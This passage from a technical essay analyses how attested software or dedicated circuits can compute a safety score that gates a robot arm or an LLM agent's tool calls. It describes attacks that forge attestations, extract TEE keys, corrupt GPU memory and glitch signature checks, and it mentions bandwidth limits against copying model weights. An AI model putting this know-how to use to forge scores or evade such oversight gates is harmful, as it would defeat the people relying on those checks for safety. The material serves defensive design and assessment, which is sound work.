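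### Attacks that need only software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that extracts the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, without physical access. The attacker needs full control of the host's software, including the ability to replace its firmware. A server's operator has this control, and malware that has taken over the machine's management functions may have it too.

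AMD designed the root secret to limit the damage from old, faulty firmware. The chip derives a separate secret for each firmware version, from which the attestation key follows. In simplified form,

secret(v − 1) = Hash(secret(v)), with secret(255) = the root secret

Firmware version 20 can calculate the secret for version 19, but not the reverse. If an attacker uses a fault in version 19 to steal its secret, the verifier can require version 20 and reject everything the attacker signs. An attacker with the root secret can calculate every version's secret and sign as any version, so requiring a newer version no longer helps.

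Shen and Qin disagree with AMD about whether the attack needs a response. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the first step exploits known flaws that AMD dealt with in 2021, and does not work on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. But the attacker in Shen and Qin's model can reinstall older firmware, and nobody can change the code that accepts it, because that code is in the chip's read-only memory. When Shen and Qin reported the second step in April 2026, AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on the first step.

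Shen and Qin's result is a good reason to exclude Milan processors from a gate that has to restrain its operator. Used ones are risky for other purposes too, because a previous owner may have extracted the secret before selling the chip.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software-only attack on AMD servers. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack gives a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory and succeeds every time. It can also forge attestation reports, and according to *Fabricked* (2026), none of SEV-SNP's own mechanisms detects this. The paper outlines two mitigations.

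A host may also be able to damage data without forging a report. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* reports that a malicious hypervisor on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors could cause a protected machine to lose recent changes to its memory.

AMD's response to a flaw in its microcode loader shows how repair is meant to work. The flaw let an attacker with administrator rights on the host load malicious microcode, which AMD says could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of protected machines. AMD released firmware updates to computer makers. SecurityWeek reports that a protected machine can then use its attestation report to confirm that the fix is active.

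### Memory faults on GPUs

Software can also cause errors in a GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needed only permission to run ordinary programs on the same GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with error correction switched off. The attacker could read and change other programs' GPU memory and eventually take over the whole computer.

In one test, an attack that changed library code in GPU memory, but not the model weights, cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. Hashes of the weights and of the library file on disk would still have been correct. If the arm's controller uses such a GPU for both the camera model and other software, a fault in that other software may be enough to falsify the score.

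Error correction makes this attack harder but reduces speed by up to 10% and available memory by 6%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that leave it off by default on cards of this kind. Similar attacks on ordinary computer memory have succeeded despite error correction, so it is not a complete defence. Nobody had demonstrated such an attack on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory when the paper appeared. NVIDIA told the researchers it might update its security notice.

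The arm's builder can turn on error correction and keep all other programs off the GPU. Slalom's checks would also help, because the TEE would detect a wrong matrix product whatever its cause.

### Faults in the attested program

Even if the hardware works as intended, malicious input can hijack the score program without changing its measurement, which captures "identity, not behavior" (Asad et al.). Control-flow attestation can reveal some of these attacks on small devices, but the usual TEEs on larger machines do not provide it.

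If a TEE protects a whole virtual machine, the startup measurement may not cover everything its operating system executes. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack in which a malicious host injected code through configuration tables it supplied at startup. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel's TDX firmware can measure these tables if the provider configures it correctly. It also reports that Google's cloud published no signed reference values for the tables, which a verifier needs to check whether a table is safe.

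A repaired score program still needs the same protection against rollback as thresholds do. If version 2.1 corrects a fault in version 2.0, the verifier's operator must remove 2.0's measurement as soon as the arm runs 2.1, and the gate must reject any older list of approved measurements.

### Firmware versions and revocation

Each response to these failures covers only some cases. The table shows how the responses apply to three situations the arm's builder could face.

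| Response | Key stolen from another machine | Owner opens the arm's controller | Fault in the score program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum firmware version | Helps only against known flaws | Helps only against known flaws | No help |
| Revocation | Helps once somebody discovers the theft | Helps once somebody discovers it | Helps if the verifier removes the old measurement |
| Proof of data centre | Helps | Does not apply in a factory | No help |
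| Organisation's endorsement | Helps | No help | No help |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | No help | Helps from the next inspection | No help |
| Hardware from two vendors | Thief needs a key from each | Owner has to break both | No help if both run the same program |
| Short-lived keys | No help if it is an attestation key | Helps if access was brief | No help |

A verifier can require a minimum firmware version, but that may not be enough. AMD's update for the physical-access flaw it described in August 2026 left the boot loader's version number unchanged on Milan processors. The verifier also has to check a separate bit in the attestation report that AMD lists for this fix. Asad and colleagues add that the newest report format shows which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now.

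Firmware updates also take time to arrive. In its May 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) lists the dates it released firmware to computer manufacturers and tells owners to ask their manufacturer for the update. If the verifier raises the minimum version on the day of AMD's announcement, the arm may stop for weeks, but waiting leaves the gate running with a published flaw. The builder should agree on a deadline beforehand and decide how the cell will operate if no update arrives by then.

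Revocation cancels one chip's certificate. The verifier then rejects everything signed with that chip's key, if it has the latest revocation list. A verifier that downloads the list once a week may accept a revoked key for up to a week. A bigger problem is that somebody first has to discover that the key was stolen, and a thief who uses it sparingly arouses little suspicion.

### Proof of a known data centre

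An attestation certifies which code runs, but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence of location from the cloud provider, which certifies the key of the server's TPM, the measuring chip that Sokolov emulated. The protocol ties the TPM's statement to the TEE's attestation, so nobody can combine statements from two machines. If the proof is valid, a verifier knows that the TEE runs in a data centre whose guards should keep out a TEE.fail attacker.

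The provider then becomes a trusted party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This argument is plausible for a large company with many customers, but a government can order a provider to cooperate in secret, which matters if the gate enforces a treaty.

Some cloud attestations already identify the provider. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Amazon signs the attestations of its Nitro Enclaves and Microsoft certifies the keys of protected machines on Azure, while Google offered no equivalent for TDX or SEV-SNP when the essay appeared. The essay also notes that Nitro does not encrypt memory in hardware. Proof-of-Guardrail runs on Nitro, so it depends on Amazon's staff as well as its software.

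An alliance also called Proof of Cloud keeps a register of chips and their locations. Several organisations run it jointly, so a verifier does not have to rely on the provider alone. The essay reports that only the first of three planned levels was in operation. At this level, people confirm in person which provider controls a machine, which is hard to extend to large numbers of processors.

TPMs add delay and can have faults of their own. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM to produce a statement and 300 for a virtual one. That delay is acceptable at startup but slow if repeated for every decision. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a flaw in widely shared TPM code that could let an ordinary program read data stored in the TPM.

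For the arm, a data-centre proof could cover a remote scoring server. The gate itself has to stay in the factory.

### Endorsement by an organisation

TEE Anchor suits the factory better because it needs no TPM and works for any organisation:

1. The inspector's organisation reads the unique chip number from the controller's attestation or the manufacturer's certificate.
2. It signs a certificate for that number.
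3. At each attestation, the verifier first makes its usual checks.
4. It then compares the chip number in the attestation with the one in the organisation's certificate.

A key stolen from a server elsewhere fails the last step, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a different chip number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate as soon as it suspects tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator.

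Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If the inspector endorses the controller and leaves, the owner can open it later and the chip number will still match. Intel's own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, has the same limit. An endorsement's reliability therefore depends on how well the machine is physically protected after signing.

### Enclosures, two vendors and short-lived keys

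A tamper-evident enclosure reveals that somebody has opened it only when an inspector checks it. If inspections are 90 days apart, an owner who breaks the seal just after one can forge scores for almost three months. An enclosure that erases the controller's keys when opened reacts immediately, but a false alarm also erases the keys and stops the arm until someone installs new ones. Its sensors also need power, including during transport and storage.

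It is still uncertain how much such enclosures can withstand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against tampering among the open challenges for AI hardware, with states among the possible attackers. A good enclosure may well deter a factory owner who wants fewer stoppages, but a state with its own laboratory can practise on identical enclosures until it can open one without leaving traces.

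A builder can also run the score program on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and have the gate release the arm only if both scores are below the threshold. This is a strong defence against software attacks that affect one vendor, such as Fabricked. It is weaker against an owner who has both machines in one cabinet, because TEE.fail works on both vendors' processors. Placing one machine with the owner and the other with the inspector is better, because the owner can then falsify only one score.

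Faults shared by both machines limit the benefit of using two. If each machine had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and the two were independent, the chance of both being compromised would be 0.01%. A 0.5% chance of an exploitable fault in their shared score program would raise this to about 0.5%. The inspector could run a different model on the second machine, but two different models disagree more often, which causes more stoppages.

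Short-lived session keys help when the attacker has access only once. If the keys expire after eight hours, a visiting technician who copies one can use it for at most that long, but an owner can copy the next one. Anyone with the attestation key can also set up new sessions, so the endorsement of that key should expire too. The inspector's organisation could issue 30-day certificates and renew them only after checking the seal. After a suspected theft, a factory reset gives an Intel machine a new identity, so old endorsements no longer match it.

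### Questions for an assessor

1. Whom does the gate have to restrain, and can that person spend 15 minutes alone with the hardware? If so, the processor vendor's promise does not cover the case, and the enclosure and its inspection have to.
2. Which exact processors and GPUs does the system use, and did the builder buy them new? The answer should include the GPU's error-correction setting and every other program that runs on it.
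3. Which chips does the verifier accept? The assessor can present a genuine attestation from an identical machine that is not on the list, which the gate should reject.
4. Which firmware versions and fix indicators does the verifier require? The records should show how long the last important update took to reach the machine.
5. How quickly does revocation take effect? The assessor can have a test certificate revoked and measure the time until the gate holds the arm.
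6. What can change the program's behaviour without changing its measurement? The builder should have a list that includes the host's configuration tables, debug modes and every input from outside.
7. When did someone last remove an old score program from the approved list, and does the gate reject an older copy of that list?
8. Who inspects the seal, how often, and who can restart the arm after finding it broken? If the owner can do all of this alone, the seal does not restrain the owner.
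9. What would still stop the arm if someone could forge every attestation? The answer should name parts that work without the score, such as the switch on the fence door, and give the date of their last test.

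## Computing the score in hardware instead

A builder may want a circuit to compute the score instead of attested software, because malware cannot rewrite wiring. This hardware can be one of three kinds. A formula circuit turns the model's outputs into a score but leaves the model itself to software. An accelerator runs the whole model, including any repeated random passes. A noise-based device also runs the model, but gets its randomness from physical variation in its components.

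### A circuit for the formula

The arm needs very little circuitry for its score. The camera model calculates a raw value z for each class and then converts these values into probabilities. A circuit can skip the conversion, because

1 − p(empty) < 0.05 exactly when z(empty) − z(occupied) > ln 19 ≈ 2.944

One subtraction and one comparison are therefore enough. A model with more classes needs a sum:

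S = Σ exp(z_c − z_max)

Here z_max is the highest raw value, and the sum S runs over all the other classes. The score, which is one minus the highest probability, equals S/(1 + S), so it is below 0.05 when S is below 0.0526. The circuit can read the exponentials from a stored table. If the designer rounds every entry up, the only mistake rounding can cause is holding the arm unnecessarily. A circuit that processes one class per clock cycle at 100 MHz takes 10 microseconds for 1,000 classes.

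*A Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine* (2021) describes a fabricated circuit for a different formula, Bayes' law, which combines several pieces of evidence into one probability. Memristors, components whose electrical resistance stores a value, hold the numbers it needs. The circuit represents a probability as a stream of bits, so 0.4 is a stream with 40% ones. A single AND gate can multiply two independent streams, so inputs of 0.5 and 0.4 produce a stream with 20% ones. Each measured result was an average over 255 clock cycles, so it moves in steps of about 0.004, and a threshold of 0.05 corresponds to only 13 ones. Those steps are coarse for a safety gate, but a circuit of this kind could combine evidence from the arm's camera, pressure mat and laser scanner.

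A formula can also include the condition of the hardware that ran the model. Hariri and Fischer (2026), in *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems*, use

T = αc + β(1 − σ) + γ(1 − d) + δf

where c is the model's confidence, σ its noise, d its drift from calibrated behaviour and f the freshness of the result. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1, and a higher T means more trust. The system accepts an output with a high T, rejects one with a low T and sends the rest to another computer for a closer check. On simulated outputs, the complete system reduced the rate of unsafe acceptance from about 61.5% to 5.0%. The formula ran in software and took about 2 microseconds per output, so a circuit would save almost no time.

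A weighted sum is risky for a gate because good values can offset a bad one. With four equal weights, a completely stale result that is perfect in every other respect still gets a T of 0.75. The arm's gate should check freshness separately and hold if that check fails.

Like a bare comparator, a formula circuit is only as trustworthy as its inputs. Malware can start the arm by sending the circuit raw values of 10 for "empty" and 0 for "occupied". The model's outputs therefore need an attestation or a check like Slalom's, and with either in place, there is little reason to compute the formula in hardware instead of software.

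### An accelerator for repeated passes

An accelerator closes this gap by running the network itself. *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Monte Carlo dropout on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal wiring depends on a configuration file. The networks it runs classify satellite radar images. In each pass, a small circuit switches off some channels in selected layers, and the score is the standard deviation of the outputs across passes.

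| | Network with 5 convolutional layers | Network with 10 convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes on the FPGA | 0.70 ms | 3.64 ms |
| Three passes on a GPU | 9.65 ms | 16.73 ms |
| Energy per pass on the FPGA | 0.89 mJ | 5.64 mJ |
| Energy per pass on the GPU | 360 mJ | 625 mJ |
| Expected calibration error | 0.008 to 0.014 | 0.013 to 0.074 |

The FPGA's times come from the design software's reports, so a builder should measure them on the finished board. Three passes are also very few. The rule that gives a sampling error of 16% for the spread of 20 passes gives 50% for three. At the same pace, 20 passes would take about 5 and 24 milliseconds, both short enough to fit between two frames of the arm's camera.

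The calibration error depended heavily on where the dropout circuits were placed. For the larger network, two arrangements with almost the same accuracy had errors of 0.074 and 0.013. On an FPGA, the builder can change the arrangement by loading a new configuration file, but a custom chip built with the worse arrangement would keep it permanently. More generally, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that dropout often underestimates the uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge.

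### Randomness from the components themselves

Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution, and every pass draws new weights from these distributions. Generating and moving the random numbers takes a lot of energy in a digital chip, so some designers use components whose behavior is naturally random.

The most complete measured example is a heartbeat classifier by Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks*. Programming a memristor to the same value twice gives two slightly different resistances. This is normally a defect, but here it does the sampling:

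1. Training finds a mean and a spread for each of the network's 656 weights. A penalty during training keeps these within what memristors can produce.
2. The chips store 50 copies of the network. Each weight is the difference between two memristors, because mean and spread are too closely linked in a single one.
3. The random variation makes every copy slightly different.
4. All the copies classify the same heartbeat, and their disagreement shows how unfamiliar it is.

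The network filled 75 chips and classified 75% of heartbeats correctly, compared with an average of 79% for the same kind of network in software. Its disagreement score separated known from unknown heart conditions with an AUC of 0.99. A second score, for ambiguity, was above 0.5 for 97% of the wrong answers and unknown conditions, but a gate with that threshold would also hold 38% of the correct answers.

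Bonnet and colleagues estimate that a complete chip would need 0.7 to 2.5 nanojoules per heartbeat. A microcontroller needed 170 microjoules for the same calculation, at least 68,000 times as much. The experiment did not show this saving, because software calculated the activation functions and the converters that turn analogue currents into numbers were outside the chips.

In this design, randomness enters only when someone programs the chip. An attacker gains little by repeating a run, because the same 50 networks run again. However, no two chips contain the same weights, so a verifier can't check them against a common hash, and the builder has to repeat the threshold test on every chip.

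Other devices draw fresh noise for each pass. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chip, designed for drones that search for missing people. The chip programs groups of 16 memory transistors to random states once. For each random number, it switches on eight of the 16 and adds their currents. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight, and the sums roughly follow a bell curve.

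Only the last layer of the detection network uses these numbers, in 20 passes per image. Processing an image takes an estimated 13.8 milliseconds and 3.70 millijoules in total. The expected calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.055 for an ordinary network. These figures combine measurements of real transistors with simulations, since nobody has built the complete chip, and they leave out the few layers that need a separate processor. In simulated frost, the calibration error rose to 0.12, so even with a good noise source, the builder still has to test under the conditions of use.

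The arm's gate would also need a secret, unpredictable source for choosing the eight transistors. The design uses a 16-bit shift register, which runs through at most 65,535 states in a fixed order. This does not matter for the drone's accuracy, but an attacker who works out the current state can wait for a favourable one before requesting a score from the gate.

Claims about noise-based chips often cover only the generation of random numbers. *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2025), for example, compares its hardware with ordinary circuits by the time needed to generate one number. In the drone chip, generating random numbers uses 0.4% of the energy for a matrix calculation, while the analogue-to-digital converters use 99%. A builder should therefore ask for the time and energy needed to compute the complete score.

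*Bayes2IMC* (Katti, Ruah and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy close to that of software for a larger model, with 14 million parameters, on a design based on phase-change memory. But a device cannot produce every distribution that a model might need. *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks* (Borras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this limit for processors that compute with light. One image network detected unfamiliar inputs almost as well as it did without the limit, provided the weakest available noise stayed below 45% of the value it acted on. Training can compensate for the device within such limits, but beyond them the designer has to change the hardware.

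### Which risks a circuit removes

If one chip reads the camera, runs the network and computes the score with fixed wiring, several attacks on software no longer apply. An oversized frame cannot overwrite a return address, because the chip has none. Malware cannot interrupt the run after two of five passes, replace the program between two checks or return 0.01 for every frame.

The chip still needs genuine inputs and the agreed weights. If it loads the weights from ordinary memory at startup, malware can replace them, so they must be checked against a known hash or fixed in the chip. The gate's other checks and the tests of the model are still as necessary as with attested software.

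### Risks that a circuit adds

The builder cannot patch a fixed circuit. Correcting software that overflows a score of 65,536 to 0 takes a line of code and a new approved measurement. If the same mistake is in the wiring, the owner has to replace every chip or stop using them.

The factory may also make a chip that differs from the design. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for trusted hardware in AI governance, because outsiders cannot see how vendors design, make and deliver chips. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal deliberate tampering. For example, a hidden circuit could set the score to 0 when a particular 64-bit pattern appears in the input. Testing every pattern at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

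Attested software relies on chips with the same problem, but many other people use those chips, and independent researchers look for faults in them. A custom score chip may have no one but its builder checking it. Publishing the design helps, and Gloria Z lists projects that already do this for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Manufacture is still hard to inspect, but a buyer can open some chips and compare them with the design. If 10% of the chips in a delivery don't match, opening 29 randomly chosen chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This sampling can't detect a single chip that someone replaced inside the arm's cabinet.

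Analogue devices change with temperature and age. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the standard deviation of thermal noise as

√(4kTΔf / R)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, Δf the range of frequencies measured and R the resistance. Between 20 and 60 °C, the noise grows by about 7%. If someone cools the chip from 20 to −40 °C with freezer spray, it falls by 11%. The random passes then disagree less, so the score falls too.

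The drone chip is also sensitive to temperature. The average current from its transistors is about ten times the standard deviation, so if warming changes that average by 1%, every random weight shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. Enciso and colleagues correct the average only once, when they set up the chip, which is not enough if the temperature changes later.

Wear can also lower the score. Enciso and colleagues found that reprogramming their transistors for every random number would halve the range of the noise within 30,000 cycles. At 10 million cycles per second, that takes 3 milliseconds, so their chip programs them only once. If a noise source fails completely, all 20 passes give the same answer, the disagreement is zero and the gate releases the arm. The chip should therefore measure the spread of its random numbers and hold the arm if the spread leaves the tested range.

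Finally, a custom circuit fixes how the score is computed years before anyone trains the models it will be used on. A circuit designed for the arm's two-class camera model, for example, could not compare five sampled answers from a language model. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add a function to the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Add-on components are quicker, but they need more protection on their way to the customer and may be easier to disconnect.

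### The two designs compared

The hardware column describes chips that run the whole model. A formula circuit on its own leaves most of the left column in place.

| | Attested software | Model and score in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted parts | Processor, firmware, signing key, score program and libraries | Chip design, factory, delivery, weights and any configuration file |
| Time per decision | About 1.4 s on the VECODI board, much less on faster processors | 0.7 to 14 ms in the examples with published times |
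| Cost | Ordinary processors, more energy per decision | Specialist design work, plus manufacture for a custom chip; little energy per decision |
| Model size | Up to large language models | 656 weights to 14 million parameters in the examples above |
| Changing the score | New program and new approved measurement | New chip, or a new configuration file for an FPGA |
| Evidence for an outsider | A signed statement for each decision | None unless the chip can sign; otherwise design files and opened samples |
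| Physical attacks | Theft of keys through the memory bus, opening the processor | Swapping the chip, bridging its output, disturbing its temperature or voltage |

A chip that holds all its weights has no external memory bus for an attacker to tap, which is an advantage over the servers that TEE.fail broke. But if the score chip switches on the motors through a wire, an attacker who opens the cabinet can connect that wire to the power supply.

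Hardware makes most sense for a small device that does one stable job for years on a battery. A heart monitor that classifies one beat per second with a microcontroller would use 170 microwatts for the calculation, which would drain a button cell holding 2,000 joules in about four and a half months. A hardware classifier using 2.5 nanojoules per beat would hardly affect the battery. The job is also stable, because heartbeats will look much the same next year. And because no software computes the score, a remote attacker would have little to alter.

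Attested software has the advantage over a circuit when the score still needs to improve. Llama Guard let through 46% of unsafe chat content in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, and an owner will want to replace a filter like that as soon as a better one exists. Replacing attested software takes a new approved measurement and a new threshold test. Attested software also gives an inspector evidence about each decision, which a circuit can't do without a signing key. If the circuit has a key, the inspector has to trust the key and whoever installed it, as with any attestation.

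### A simple circuit behind a richer score

A builder can combine the two by using attested software to check the picture and a simple circuit to check something that needs no neural network. The gate releases the arm only if both checks pass.

The circuit needs its own sensor, because if it receives the camera model's outputs, it repeats the model's mistakes. For the arm, it could read the laser scanner and hold whenever anything is closer than the distance a person can walk before the arm stops. Suppose the camera score releases 1% of unsafe cases and the scanner circuit misses 2%. If the misses are independent, both fail in 0.02% of unsafe cases, or one in 5,000. They would fail together more often if the misses were correlated, for example because a pile of boxes hid a person from both sensors. The circuit would add few unnecessary holds. If the camera score holds 15% of safe starts and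 the circuit holds 1%, the two together hold about 16%.

Hariri and Fischer's three outcomes suggest that the circuit could reject obviously bad cases within microseconds and forward only the rest to the slower computer for attested scoring. The circuit should not be able to accept a case alone, because an attacker would then only have to get past the simpler check.

Some limits need no score. Gloria Z gives the example of a robot with soft edges that cannot lift more than 5 kilograms or move faster than 10 centimetres per second. Such a robot is unlikely to injure anyone even if its safety training fails. That speed may be too slow for production, but the limits suit the maintenance mode, when a technician works inside the cell.

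### Reprogrammable logic with an attestation

An FPGA can compute the score in circuits and still accept a new model. Its configuration file then needs the same protection as a program:

1. The developer builds the file from published source code, and the inspector adds its hash to the approved list.
2. When the FPGA starts, a fixed part of the chip hashes the file before the configured circuits begin to work.
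3. The chip signs this measurement and the gate's nonce, and the gate and the configured circuits agree on a session key, as with attested software.
4. For each decision, the circuits read the camera, run the network and authenticate the score together with hashes of the frame and the action.

The chip has no operating system that malware could take over, and interrupts cannot stop a run. However, some FPGAs allow changes to part of the wiring while the rest runs. The builder has to disable this feature, or malware could change the score circuit after the measurement. As with software, weights in a separate file need their own hash, and the gate has to reject old versions.

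Many FPGAs can reject any configuration file that lacks the owner's signature. That protects the owner against malware, but it doesn't show an inspector which of the owner's files is running, so the builder needs a chip that also reports a signed measurement of the file it has loaded. The signature check at startup can also be attacked physically. Petrie and Aarne describe how briefly disturbing the supply voltage during a signature check can make some devices accept false firmware, so the builder should test whether the same attack works on the FPGA.

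The inspector also has to confirm that the file was built from the published source. Gloria Z recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone produce an identical file from the same source and tools. For an FPGA, this means recording the exact version and settings of the design software.

### Which design suits the robot arm

For a single arm that starts a few times a minute, attested software with a fixed comparison in the gate is the better choice. A custom chip would save energy, but that hardly matters because the arm has mains power. The chip would also make it much harder to retrain the camera model, which the owner will want to do when the pallets or the lighting change.

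The arm also gains little from extreme speed. If a program computes the score in 50 milliseconds, a circuit that takes 5 milliseconds shortens the distance a person can walk before the arm stops by only 7 centimetres. Speed matters more when choosing between an FPGA and a small microcontroller. Twenty dropout passes would take about 23 seconds on the VECODI board, but probably well under a second on an FPGA. A builder who needs repeated passes in a small, sealed cabinet therefore has a good reason to use an FPGA with an attested configuration.

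In either case, the scanner circuit is worth adding. It does not need retraining when the camera model changes, and it keeps working if someone steals the attestation key. A manufacturer of thousands of identical arms could put the circuit on a custom chip after years of use have shown that the rule is right.

### Which design suits a language model that calls tools

Now suppose a large language model can send emails, make payments and run commands on a server. A useful score might come from a second model that judges each proposed action, or from asking the first model several times and comparing the actions it proposes. Both methods take a lot of computation, and both will change whenever the developer finds a new type of mistake.

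Noise-based hardware holds far too few weights to compute the score. The drone chip fits at most 6.9 million in 76 square millimetres. At the same density, an eight-billion-parameter classifier such as Llama Guard 3 would need about 88,000 square millimetres, more than a whole 300-millimetre silicon wafer. Gloria Z also considers a chip with the weights fixed in its metal layers too restrictive for advanced models, because each model would need its own manufacturing process and developers release new models frequently.

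Attested software on a server with a protected GPU therefore fits better. Tool calls often take seconds, so adding about 100 milliseconds for attestation is acceptable, and the signed statement can include a hash of the exact call. A formula circuit for the model's token probabilities would add little, because it would depend on software for its inputs and would approve errors that the model makes with high confidence.

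Simple hardware can still enforce limits that do not depend on a score. If the gate holds the only payment key and allows ten payments a day of up to 100 euros each, forged scores can cost the owner at most 1,000 euros a day. If the server's only outgoing cable carries 1 megabit per second, copying 16 gigabytes of model weights takes about 36 hours, while ordinary text replies pass without delay.

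Commands on the server are harder, because no simple rule separates a harmless command from a dangerous one. A command that deletes a folder may be routine cleanup, or it may destroy the only backup. For these commands, the builder has to rely mainly on the attested score, and can limit the damage by running them on a separate machine that can be restored.
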